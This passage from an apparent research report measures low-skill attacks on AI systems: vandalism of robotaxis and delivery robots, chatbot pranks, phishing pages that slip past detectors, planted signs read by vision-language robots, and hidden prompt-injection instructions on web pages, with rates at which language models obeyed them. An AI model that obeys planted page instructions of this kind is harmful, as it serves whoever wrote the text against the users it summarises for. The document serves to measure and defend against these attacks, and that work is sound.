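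Attacks that the researchers tailored to a particular defence often got past it. This is a serious weakness against a skilled attacker, but a casual attacker who copies a file cannot tailor it. Against casual attackers, it matters more whether a defence recognises patches unlike those in its training data. Zheng and colleagues found that several defences did badly on the two clothing patterns at first and improved after retraining on a more varied collection. After retraining, one defence's score on one of these patterns rose from 4% to 71%, but another defence reached only 22%.

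A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a measured success rate. One type covers different parts of a picture with masks large enough to hide any patch up to a chosen size. If the label stays the same under every combination of masks, a patch of that size cannot have changed it. Earlier methods of this type could guarantee the label of a clean picture but not of one that already contained a successful attack. Operators need a guarantee for both, because they cannot know in advance which pictures are clean.

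In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test classifiers. The pictures were 224 pixels wide and the adversarial patches were 16 pixels wide, covering about half of one percent of the area. Among the pictures where the attack had fooled the undefended model, their method recovered the correct label and guaranteed it in 35.1% of cases, while an earlier method could not guarantee any. With patches twice as wide, their method's figure was 24.8%.

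An operator could use such a certificate to decide when to trust an automated reading. Without one, the software could ask for a second picture or refer the case to a person. But the guarantee does not cover larger patches, which a casual attacker could use, and Zhou and colleagues tested only digital pictures.

Speed is another obstacle. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, while a car's camera produces many pictures a second. The method would be easier to use in an automated check of one uploaded photograph per customer, if the customer is willing to wait a few seconds.

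### Written signs and robots that can read

Some newer robots and vehicles interpret their surroundings with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together. These machines can respond to the words on a sign, so someone could try to mislead them with ordinary writing instead of a calculated pattern, which is a physical form of prompt injection.

Engineers build in the ability to read signs because it is useful. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot with a model that takes warning signs into account. The researchers edited photographs of signs to remove the explicit instructions and leave only a general warning. The model still identified what the signs were for, and the edits did not make its navigation substantially worse. The test covered normal use with no attacker, but a prankster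 would rely on the same ability.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) introduces the term "trust boundary confusion" for the problem that a vehicle has to obey genuine traffic lights and road signs but receives planted text through the same camera. A machine that ignored all writing would be safe from planted signs but would also miss real warnings.

In the road tests, calculated patterns usually failed on the production cars, probably in part because the attackers had to compute them on other models. This offers little reassurance about written signs, which do not depend on the details of one model in the same way, since any model that reads well enough can understand them. Whether a robot would act on a sign depends on how much weight its designers give to text in the scene.

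### What a success rate leaves out

A test on real equipment can prove that an attack is possible. Wang and colleagues showed that two altered stop signs could defeat a car that anyone can buy. With enough runs, a test can also measure how reliably an attack works for a given speed, distance, angle and lighting. Manufacturers can use these results to find and fix weak functions before anyone exploits them.

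A test cannot show who would carry out the attack or how often, because researchers carry it out themselves and decide how many attempts to make. Other people need a reason to go to the trouble, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who only wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

Risk depends on how often an attack is attempted as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose that an altered sign works every time on one model of car. It causes no missed signs if nobody puts one up, but a single altered sign on a road that 1,000 of these cars use each day causes 1,000 misses a day until somebody removes it. Most of those misses might do no harm because a human driver can still see the sign, but a driverless car has no such protection.

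Companies therefore cannot estimate p, the share of inputs that are attacks, from a laboratory success rate. They need records of what people have done to vehicles and robots in public.

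## Case reports of attacks on robotaxis and delivery robots

Police, prosecutors and reporters have documented attacks on robotaxis and delivery robots in several American cities. The attackers used eggs, knives, fireworks, traffic cones and their feet, and none of the cases below involved an adversarial example. Some attackers harass the machines repeatedly, while others damage them suddenly, alone or in a crowd. Protesters obstruct the machines, and passengers occasionally misuse them. Surprisingly few of the cases involve theft.

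### About 30 eggings in Denver

Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver to the public on 1 September 2026, according to VnExpress' *Robotaxi bị chặn đường, ném trứng* (2026). Police believe one man has repeatedly egged the company's cars since then. He stops his own car in front of a robotaxi, blocks it in with traffic cones and throws eggs, sometimes without leaving his seat. He then drives away, leaving the robotaxi stuck in the road.

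Sarnowski's *Why is a man egging Waymo taxis?* (2026) describes the suspect as a bearded man in his forties with a ponytail. He drives a silver Toyota Corolla from a fleet that leases cars to drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) notes that Lyft competes with Waymo and suggests that the man may resent driverless taxis. That is a reasonable guess, but the police have not publicly identified him, and the leased car does not prove that he drives for Lyft.

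Stumpf reports that the police have photographs and video of him and know which company the car belongs to. Prosecutors had still brought no charges by early December. A spokesman for the district attorney said prosecutors did not believe anyone had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Waymo disagrees, since it has to take each car out of service and clean it. Sarnowski reports that prosecutors are still collecting evidence of possible damage and plan to look for a legal way to make him stop, together with the city attorney.

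Police records alone would have missed more than three-quarters of Waymo's incidents. Waymo counts at least 30, but its investigator reported only seven to the police, according to a news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). VnExpress explains that the investigator had authority to seek prosecution for only seven. Tangermann writes that seven eggings took place in October alone. These may be the same seven, because the police report dates from that month.

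The case also bears on whether cameras can replace the driver as a taxi's guardian. The man has returned about 30 times to cars with visible cameras. Piza and colleagues found that cameras reduced crime when staff watched them and could respond. In Denver the cameras recorded everything, but nobody could reach the man before he left, and so far he has faced no penalty. The cameras may still deter other people, but case reports would not show this.

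Tangermann explains that Waymo's software treats traffic cones as marking an area a car must not enter. The software therefore recognised the cones correctly, and a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples would have left the robotaxis just as stuck.

### What the eggings cost

Reports of the cleaning costs differ widely. Stumpf writes that Waymo has had to pay up to $2,000 to clean the egged cars, which could mean $2,000 for each car or for all of them. If it means each car, the 30 eggings cost at most $60,000. Tangermann puts the total at roughly $2,000, which is about $67 per incident, or about $286 if it covers only the seven eggings that Waymo reported to the police. Tangermann's wording is clearer than Stumpf's, so $60,000 is better treated as a ceiling than as an estimate.

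The man has spent very little by comparison. If he throws a dozen eggs each time and pays $3 a dozen, thirty attacks would cost him $90 in eggs, plus some traffic cones, and each would take him a few minutes. Waymo's cleaning costs would be about 22 times what he spent on eggs on the low reading and 667 times on the high one.

Neither figure includes the fares Waymo loses while a car is at the depot, or the delay to anyone behind a stranded robotaxi. The uncertainty about cost matters because Waymo could justify a serious effort to stop one man if the eggings cost $60,000 in three months, but little more than a lawyer's letter if they cost $2,000.

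### Earlier eggings in Arizona

The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* describes police reports from Chandler and Tempe, two cities near Phoenix where Waymo was testing its vehicles in 2020. People threw eggs and ice cream cones at the vans, and one man followed them in his car all day so he could egg more of them.

Nearly all of the vans still had a backup driver behind the wheel. If taxi drivers act as guardians, these attacks should have been rare. But a backup driver may be a weak guardian, because he is unlikely to leave the van to chase someone, and an attacker in another car can be gone in seconds. The conductors on Manchester's buses were better placed to guard against vandals because they shared an enclosed space with them.

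In Arizona, local drivers complained that the vans braked abruptly and for no obvious reason, and some residents wanted the company to explain its crashes more openly. The Truth About Cars links the attacks to this frustration. The link is plausible, though the people who threw eggs did not necessarily have the same complaints as the people who wrote about the vans online.

### Tyre slashings and a repeat suspect in San Francisco

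Someone slashed the tyres of 20 driverless cars in San Francisco between 24 and 26 June 2024, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles 24-072* (2024). The police list 17 times and places across much of the city. The first four listed attacks took place within 20 minutes.

Officers arrested a 36-year-old suspect on 26 June over an overdue rental car. When a tow truck came for the car, the suspect allegedly slashed the tyres of both vehicles, broke their windows and then vandalised five more vehicles with people inside. Hostility to robotaxis therefore cannot be the whole explanation. KQED reports that the suspect left custody two days later without having to post bail. Police arrested the suspect again on 3 July after linking them to 17 more slashings from the same three days.

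The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged a suspect with 17 counts of vandalism, each involving more than $400 of damage. A separate case covered an attack on three Waymo cars travelling together. The cars' cameras recorded every incident. The defendant pleaded not guilty, and the court ordered the defendant held without bail. A public defender told KQED that the defendant needed help, not jail, and accused prosecutors of punishing poor people for the benefit of corporations.

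Waymo also sued for $21,898.76 in compensation for at least 19 cars, or about $1,150 a car, and $66,000 in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. It asked for a restraining order as well, which Futurism reports it did not get. In a second lawsuit, Waymo accused a Tesla driver of deliberately ramming one of its cars. The driver had blamed the robotaxi for the crash in an online post. The two claims total about $271,000, according to The Independent, so the ramming claim was for roughly $183,000.

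If Waymo did pay up to $2,000 to clean each car in Denver, an egging could cost it more than a set of slashed tyres. Yet the slashings led to detention without bail, while the eggings led to no charges. This is because slashing obviously damages a tyre, whereas an egged car works again after a wash. A law based only on lasting damage gives little weight to the hours when a car cannot carry passengers.

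In August 2025 prosecutors in San Francisco charged a 45-year-old man over four attacks on Waymo cars in the South of Market neighbourhood. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) dates the first to 4 July and the last to 11 August. Two took place less than half an hour apart near the same junction. A passenger was inside the car during the last attack, when the man allegedly stamped on the windscreen until it caved in. Prosecutors also alleged that he was on release in other felony cases at the time, one of which involved damage to a Waymo car. SFist (2025) describes him as well known in the neighbourhood, with a long criminal record.

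The district attorney made both announcements at the beginning of a case, so they contain only allegations. If these are true, the two series of attacks call for different responses. The first suspect drove around the city and attacked cars wherever they were, so protecting one street would have achieved little. The second stayed within one neighbourhood, where an operator could have warned its staff or rerouted its cars.

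### Sudden attacks by one or two people

Other attackers seem to have acted on impulse. On a Saturday afternoon in July 2026, a shirtless man climbed onto a Waymo car in East Hollywood, attacked the windscreen and pulled devices off the roof. A bystander filmed him, and police easily found him and arrested him on suspicion of vandalism, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). Nothing in the account suggests that he planned the attack or tried to avoid notice.

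Such attacks are more serious when someone is inside. On 9 May 2026 two men stopped a Waymo car in San Francisco's Marina District, smashed its windows and climbed on it while a passenger sat in the front seat. *Incident 1599* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, draws on one newspaper story. The car reportedly stayed where it was after one of the men grabbed the bumper, and Waymo's remote support staff declined the passenger's request to move it. The passenger reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy and said he had feared the men would kill him.

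Driving off might have injured the man holding the car's bumper, so there was a reason to keep it still. A human driver could have weighed that risk against the danger to the passenger and perhaps found a way out. Robotaxis stop for people and obstacles because this usually prevents injuries, but it also lets anyone on the street hold a car in place. The men in the Marina District and the man in Denver both exploited this weakness, and neither attack required any knowledge of software.

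The main harm in the Marina District attack was to the passenger, but a company that counted only cleaning and repair costs would see a few broken windows. Other attacks are also more dangerous than their cost suggests, because passengers may be inside. KQED reports that some of the cars with slashed tyres in 2024 were carrying people.

### Fires set by crowds

Crowds have done the most expensive damage. On 10 February 2024, about a dozen people attacked an empty Waymo car in San Francisco's Chinatown during Lunar New Year street celebrations. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* reports that they smashed the car's windows, spray-painted it and set it on fire by throwing a firework inside. Nobody reported an injury.

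The attack began just before 9 p.m., and the car was already burning when firefighters arrived at 9.03. A guard sent from elsewhere could hardly have arrived in time. The many onlookers cheered, although Felson and Clarke would normally count passers-by like these as guardians. In a crowd, an attacker may gain an audience instead of facing a greater risk, so the busiest streets are not always the safest for a robotaxi.

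The attackers' motive was unclear. Some San Franciscans had been angry about driverless cars for months, after reports that the cars blocked traffic and emergency vehicles. But a stationary car in a street full of people with fireworks might have attracted vandals whatever they thought of robotaxis.

During protests against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people damaged at least six Waymo cars, burning some of them completely, according to Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*. They also vandalised electric scooters. Mathews considers it possible that the cars were just in the wrong place as the protests escalated. The passengers had got out before the attacks, and Waymo stopped serving the city centre.

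Analysts have estimated that each car, with its sensors, costs between $150,000 and $200,000. Losing all six would have cost $900,000 to $1.2 million, or 15 to 20 times the highest estimate for the Denver eggings. The true figure was probably lower, because some of the cars did not burn. One burned car, at $150,000, costs as much as about 130 cars with slashed tyres. Burning batteries also release toxic gases, and the Los Angeles police warned people to keep away from the area.

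A company can foresee some of these occasions. The date of Lunar New Year is known in advance, even though nobody knew that a crowd would attack a car in Chinatown that night, and the Los Angeles protests lasted for days. It is much harder to predict whether the man in Denver will attack on a given evening, but each of his attacks costs far less.

### Obstruction as a protest

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video encouraging people to disable robotaxis with traffic cones. Fortune (2024) reports that the group wanted to influence a vote on letting Waymo and its rival Cruise expand. The group argued that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and watched everyone around them. KQED describes the campaign as largely non-destructive, although it disabled many cars.

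Despite the protests, regulators allowed robotaxis to operate throughout the city at all hours in August 2023. Cruise lost its permits a few months later because one of its cars had hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and the company had allegedly misled regulators about how serious the accident was.

People have kept using cones to stop robotaxis since the campaign ended. Prosecutors say that the man charged in San Francisco in 2025 also used a cone in one attack, and the man in Denver was using cones in 2026. They may not have learned the method from the video, since anyone who knows what a cone is for could have had the same idea. But once someone has shown in public that a simple trick works, other people can use it for purposes its inventors never intended. Safe Street Rebel wanted to stop cars as a protest, while the man in Denver stops them so that he can throw eggs.

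*This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old protester in Philadelphia, made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots after they appeared in parts of the city. She was arrested over an incident on 14 October 2026 and says she will block robots again.

In Denver, police arrested Marvin after she stood in front of a robot, yet in this case a man who trapped and dirtied about 30 cars remained free. The two cities have different laws, and an arrest is not a conviction. Someone who stands in front of a robot is also easier to arrest, because they are still there when officers arrive, while the egg-thrower drives away.

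Punishment may do little to deter someone like Marvin. Her arrest brought national news coverage, which a protester may welcome. If the operator knew what she objected to, it could instead try to reduce the provocation, for instance by changing where or how its robots travel.

### Attacks on delivery robots

*This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), an October 2026 New York Times report republished in The Business Times, describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded a delivery robot and pounded it. In Miami, one man tried to throw a robot off a bridge and another attacked one in the street. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves knocking a robot over and slamming it on the pavement. Their video, with a caption about protecting the world from AI, had almost 2.5 million views.

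The Sacramento video shows how the reward for vandalism can grow after the act is over. Cleaning a subway train took away a graffiti writer's audience, but the video will still be online even if the delivery company repairs its robot within the hour. The caption leaves the motive unclear, since the men may have objected to AI or may have thought the line would make the video more popular.

In another incident in the report, Jag Gonzalez, a 28-year-old in Los Angeles, found a robot lying face down on the pavement one evening and set it upright, because it cannot stand up by itself. He had rescued others before. Three hours later, he saw an unsteady pedestrian kicking the same robot on a different corner. Gonzalez tried to intervene, but the man insulted the robot and kicked it one last time.

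One story is not enough evidence that delivery robots are often attacked repeatedly, but it would not be surprising if they were. A robot that spends the whole evening among people leaving bars and restaurants has many chances to meet someone who wants to kick it. Although Gonzalez acted as a guardian, he did not prevent the final kick, but he may have made the man stop sooner.

Delivery robots are easier to disable than robotaxis. A vandal has to soil, damage or block a robotaxi to keep it out of service, but can disable a delivery robot just by tipping it over. The robot then stays out of action until a person helps. That makes it an easy target for someone acting on impulse, although the harm is small if a passer-by sets it upright a minute later.

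None of these cases involves the theft of a meal. The closest to theft was the East Hollywood case, where the man pulled devices off the car's roof, but police arrested him for vandalism and there is no sign that he meant to keep or sell them. Theft from delivery robots may still be fairly common. A stolen dinner is worth perhaps $20 and the company can refund the customer, so neither has much reason to call the police or a newspaper. Such a theft is much less likely to make the news than a man trying to throw a robot off a bridge.

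### Passengers who misuse the car

The best example of misuse by passengers is from July 2026, when police in San Mateo, California, detained two teenagers who had been drinking in the back of a Waymo car and shooting gel beads out of it. According to Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026), Waymo realised what they were doing, stopped the car and called the police.

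TNW (2026) notes that a driverless car has no adult in the front seat, but does have cameras and a company that will call the police. In San Mateo this seems to have worked as well as a human driver, and perhaps better, since a driver might have been afraid to confront the teenagers. Waymo had far less success in Denver, where it also had cameras but the egg-thrower was in his own car rather than one Waymo could stop, as the teenagers were.

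An operator therefore has much more control over passengers than over people on the street. It can also refuse them another ride. But a case that became public because the company caught the offenders doesn't show how often passengers misbehave unnoticed.

### How often it happens

The table adds up the attacks on Waymo's cars for which the reports give a number. It leaves out the Arizona eggings and the cone protests because nobody counted them. It also leaves out the disputed ramming and the misuse by passengers.

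| Case | Attacks | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, Chinatown fire, February 2024 | 1 | $150,000 to $200,000 for a replacement |
| San Francisco, tyre slashings, June 2024 | 20 | About $22,000 claimed for at least 19 cars |
| Los Angeles, protests, June 2025 | At least 6 | Up to $1.2 million if six cars were total losses |
| San Francisco, separate incident, June 2025 | 1 | Not published |
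| San Francisco, four charges, July to August 2025 | 4 | More than $400 in each of three cases |
| San Francisco, passenger trapped, May 2026 | 1 | Not published |
| East Hollywood, July 2026 | 1 | Not published |
| Denver, eggings, from September 2026 | At least 30 | $2,000 to $60,000 |
| Total | At least 64 | |

Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, so 64 attacks amount to about one for every 4.2 million miles. The real rate is certainly higher, because the table includes only incidents that reached the news or a prosecutor. In the autumn of 2026, Waymo's whole fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or about 48 million in the first twelve weeks after the Denver launch. The man in Denver alone accounts for one attack per 1.6 million of those miles.

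The national average may also hide much higher rates of attack in some cities. These reports do not give Waymo's mileage in Denver, but if the city accounted for a twentieth of the total, or 2.4 million miles, one man would have attacked a car for every 80,000 miles the company drove there. Even a rough calculation is impossible for delivery robots, because the reports of attacks on them do not include the number of miles driven or deliveries made.

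Collisions are easier to count than attacks. Westword reports that Waymo's cars have been in more than 1,600 collisions that led to police reports since the driverless service began. That is about one every 170,000 miles, and 25 times the number of attacks in the table. Collisions are probably more common, but the two counts are not comparable, because the collision count covers every collision with a police report, while the table includes only attacks that journalists and prosecutors chose to publicise.

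The costs are small for a company of this size. Assuming that every burned or damaged car in Chinatown and Los Angeles was worth $200,000 and had to be replaced, and that each Denver egging cost $2,000, the attacks with a known cost total about $1.5 million, or roughly half a cent per driverless mile. Fires and other damage by crowds account for about 94% of the total, although crowds attacked only seven of the cars. The total excludes lost fares, harm to passengers and anything unreported.

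Three suspects account for 54 of the 64 attacks, or 84%. This would be consistent with the graffiti on New York's trains, which the police blamed on about 500 people. But the figure probably exaggerates how concentrated the attacks are, since reporters are more likely to cover, and investigators to pursue, a long series by one person than a single broken mirror. Of the other ten attacks, eight took place during the Lunar New Year celebrations or the protests of June 2025.

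All 64 happened in three cities, while Waymo operates in more than ten. San Francisco may not be unusually hostile, because it has had robotaxis for longer than most cities and its newspapers follow them closely. Waymo could probably calculate much better rates. It knows how far its cars drive in each city, and it seems to keep its own records of attacks, since its count of the Denver eggings includes incidents it never reported to the police.

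## Case reports and usage data on low-skill attacks on chatbots and automated checks

Anyone with a phone can try to trick a chatbot without being near it, as a vandal must be to egg a robotaxi. The attempts described below took little or no technical skill, since people typed messages, placed an absurd order or altered a logo. Pranksters mostly embarrassed companies rather than costing them money. Larger studies of phishing pages and of hidden instructions on public web pages give a better idea of how common such methods are than a few news stories.

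### Microsoft's Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and users soon got it to post offensive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the bot had tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account for adjustments. Microsoft then apologised and confirmed it had taken Tay offline.

Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability in its chatbot, Tay. The users only had to send Tay messages, and they could expect amusement and attention, not money. Microsoft lost the use of the chatbot and some of its reputation.

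Tay was an unusually rewarding target because it posted its replies in public. Most shop chatbots answer one customer in private, so a prankster who wants an audience has to share a screenshot or a video.

### Prank orders at Taco Bell

Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, began using AI to take spoken orders at its drive-throughs in 2023. By August 2025 the system was running at more than 500 restaurants, and videos of its mistakes had drawn millions of views. In one, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water.

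BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reports that the customer's order seemingly crashed the system, while BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* reports that the order failed and an employee took over. The two accounts may describe the same event, since a customer would find it hard to tell a crash from a handover.

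Sources also differ on the motive. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a viral prank, but Ha (2025), in *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI*, writes that the customer wanted to bypass the AI and speak to a person. If so, he succeeded, and a button for reaching an employee might have prevented the episode by reducing what criminologists would call a provocation.

An even more popular video, with more than 21.5 million views on Instagram according to the BBC, shows a malfunction rather than an attack. A man orders a large Mountain Dew, and the AI keeps asking what he would like to drink. McDonald's had withdrawn AI from its own drive-throughs in 2024 after similar failures, including one in which the software mistakenly added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order. A company that counted only pranks would therefore miss many of the AI failures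 that embarrass it.

No account mentions money lost over the 18,000 cups. Taco Bell's chief digital officer said the company would coach its restaurants on when to use the AI and when employees should monitor it or step in. He also considered not using it at some drive-throughs, particularly busy ones. But by July 2026 the AI was taking orders at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026).

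The number of ordinary orders helps put the pranks in proportion. Taco Bell said in 2025 that the system had successfully handled two million orders. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that AI now handles 1.1 million orders a month at that smaller burger chain, and that the number needing an employee's help has halved since January. At that volume, 100 pranks a month would be one order in 11,000. Neither chain has published a count of pranks, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

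### A car dealer's withdrawn offer

A June 2026 case is a better test of whether chatbots cost companies money. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a car dealer's chatbot offered to buy back a customer's car at a reasonable price, and that the dealer then revoked the offer as too good. *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (Carscoops, 2026) appears to describe the same case. The customer believed he had out-negotiated a human salesman, so he was probably haggling rather than trying to trick a chatbot.

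Whether a customer haggles honestly or tricks the chatbot, the dealer is left with a promised price it does not want to honor. This dealer avoided the loss by breaking the promise, at the customer's expense. Other companies may not have that option. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies. A customer who deliberately tricked a chatbot would presumably have a weaker claim than one who believed it, so honest misunderstandings could cost a company more than tricks do. A firm limit on what the chatbot may offer would guard against both.

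### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Criminals who want money have more reason than pranksters to study the software that blocks them. A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or other company to get visitors to enter their passwords or card numbers. Security companies use automated checks to block these pages, some of which use deep learning, as many image classifiers do.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that criminals use adversarial examples against such systems. Researchers typically calculate these examples using gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change with each small change to its input. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

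Researchers obtained data from a security company's commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers took 100 of the others and tried to work out why the detector had failed on them. They found simple methods that phishers have used for decades, and no evidence of an attack computed to fool the detector.

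*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. Two researchers had given the 100 pages 147 labels in all, since one page could have several oddities. Of these labels, 100 were for a company name or logo that was missing, blurred or otherwise different from the original. A phisher needs more preparation than someone who orders 18,000 cups of water, because he has to build a page and attract victims to it, but he can make these changes without understanding machine learning or the detector.

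A blurred logo could be a deliberate attempt to get past the software or just a careless copy. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove what the attackers intended.

The sample would also miss the most successful attacks, because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A computed attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no expert would have looked at it. With only 100 pages, finding no computed attacks would be consistent with a true share of up to 3%, even if the pages were a random selection and the researchers could recognise every such attack.

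The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They do show that attackers have little need to, because crude methods already cause trouble for a commercial detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese's work and adds no new evidence.

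### Whether the pages also fool people

A phishing page that gets past the software still has to deceive a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed real phishing pages that had evaded a company's deep learning detector to 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including people who worked with computers, while most users easily recognised others. The company had supplied hundreds of such pages, most of which the researchers judged to be poorly made.

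Yuan and colleagues also compared evasive pages with ordinary phishing. They showed 470 people, split into two equal groups, 15 screenshots each, including seven of legitimate pages. One group also saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other saw pages that had evaded a detector, including some from the sample of 100. People spotted these real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. They probably did better than they would have in daily life because they had been told to look for phishing.

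Crude evasion can therefore fail, because a page strange enough to confuse the software may also make the victim suspicious. But Yuan and colleagues made altered pages of their own, and three of the four kinds deceived people about as often as ordinary phishing did. A skilled attacker could avoid this trade-off, which seems to affect many careless ones.

Phishing as a whole causes large losses, but neither study measured how much victims lost to pages that evaded a detector.

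### What researchers count as cost

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers misjudge attackers partly because they measure the wrong kind of effort. Studies usually count queries, the inputs an attacker submits to the model before one succeeds. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winning team submitted last. Using fewer queries may have taken the winners more time, which would also matter to a criminal. Both teams relied only on what they already knew about phishing.

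Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of these gave any cost in dollars, and none included the value of people's time. They conclude that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still worth having, because such attackers are more common. This is consistent with the Dutch study, in which car immobilisers kept hindering occasional thieves after skilled ones had learned to bypass them.

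### Hidden instructions on public web pages

Prompt injection on web pages is easier to count than pranks on shop chatbots, because anyone can search the pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for thousands of phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 27,860 possible cases, but more than half were false alarms, such as articles explaining what prompt injection is. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages.

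That is about eight pages in every million. The cases were concentrated on 285 of the 24.8 million websites searched, about one in 87,000. These are minimum figures, since the search could miss unfamiliar wording and languages other than English. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, where pranksters might be more active.

In about 81% of the cases, the people who ran the website had planted the instruction themselves. Another 18% were in material that somebody else had written for the site to publish, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 220 cases, or 1.8%, were in comments and other contributions from visitors. Visitors who plant instructions in someone else's comment section resemble graffiti writers, whereas site owners are putting them on their own pages.

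To study motives, Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the instructions' apparent purposes. One instruction could have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
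| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The study has no category for jokes, so it cannot show what share was harmless. Many cases in the first row look playful, such as requests for a story about a unicorn. Others may come from site owners who want to spoil the results because they are annoyed that AI companies collect their pages. Khodayari and colleagues classify all of these as offensive, although the owners might consider it self-defence. A small group of 157 cases was more hostile and included commands to delete data.

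Attempts at gain are easier to identify. Most are cases of promotion, of which there are 1,521, but fewer people were involved than that total suggests because a single website accounts for 541 of them. Job applicants trying to impress screening software account for just 48 cases. Some employers use the same technique on applicants, hiding instructions in application forms to catch those who leave the work to an AI system.

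Google reached a similar conclusion from its own search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. It found many harmless pranks, such as an instruction telling AI systems to change their tone. Other site owners wanted to guide how AI systems summarised their pages, promote a business or keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data showed little sophistication. Some destructive instructions would have deleted all the files on a user's computer if an AI system had obeyed them, but Google considered the example it examined unlikely to work. It attributed most of what it saw to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

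Google did not publish the number of cases in each category, so "many" cannot be converted to a percentage. It reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the counts, that could mean a few dozen more cases or a few thousand. Google expects further growth because AI systems can now do more on a user's behalf and attackers can automate more of their own work. The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both searched the same archive and would have missed the same pages.

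### How often the instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had found. They gave each page to 13 language models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the hidden instruction instead in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

| Type of model | Trials | Followed the instruction | Mentioned the instruction as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
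| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

Small models accounted for 23% of the trials but 62% of the failures, so a company that uses one to save money on a simple chatbot may make the chatbot easier to trick. Models also followed the instruction more often when the researchers reduced the page to plain text (3.9% of trials) than when they kept its structure (at most 1.1%). The structure can show that a passage was hidden from human readers.

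Some of that apparent resistance came from trials that produced no summary at all. The fullest format was so long that about a quarter of the trials ended in an error. In six trials, the model identified the instruction as suspicious but followed it anyway.

These rates apply to summaries, where a successful trick usually produces a silly or useless answer. They do not measure how often a customer service chatbot with access to refunds or account details would follow such instructions, or how much harm would result. The few instructions that asked for data or tried to run commands mainly targeted customer service systems, and each could do more damage than a request for a unicorn story.

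### Cheap attempts, distance and copying

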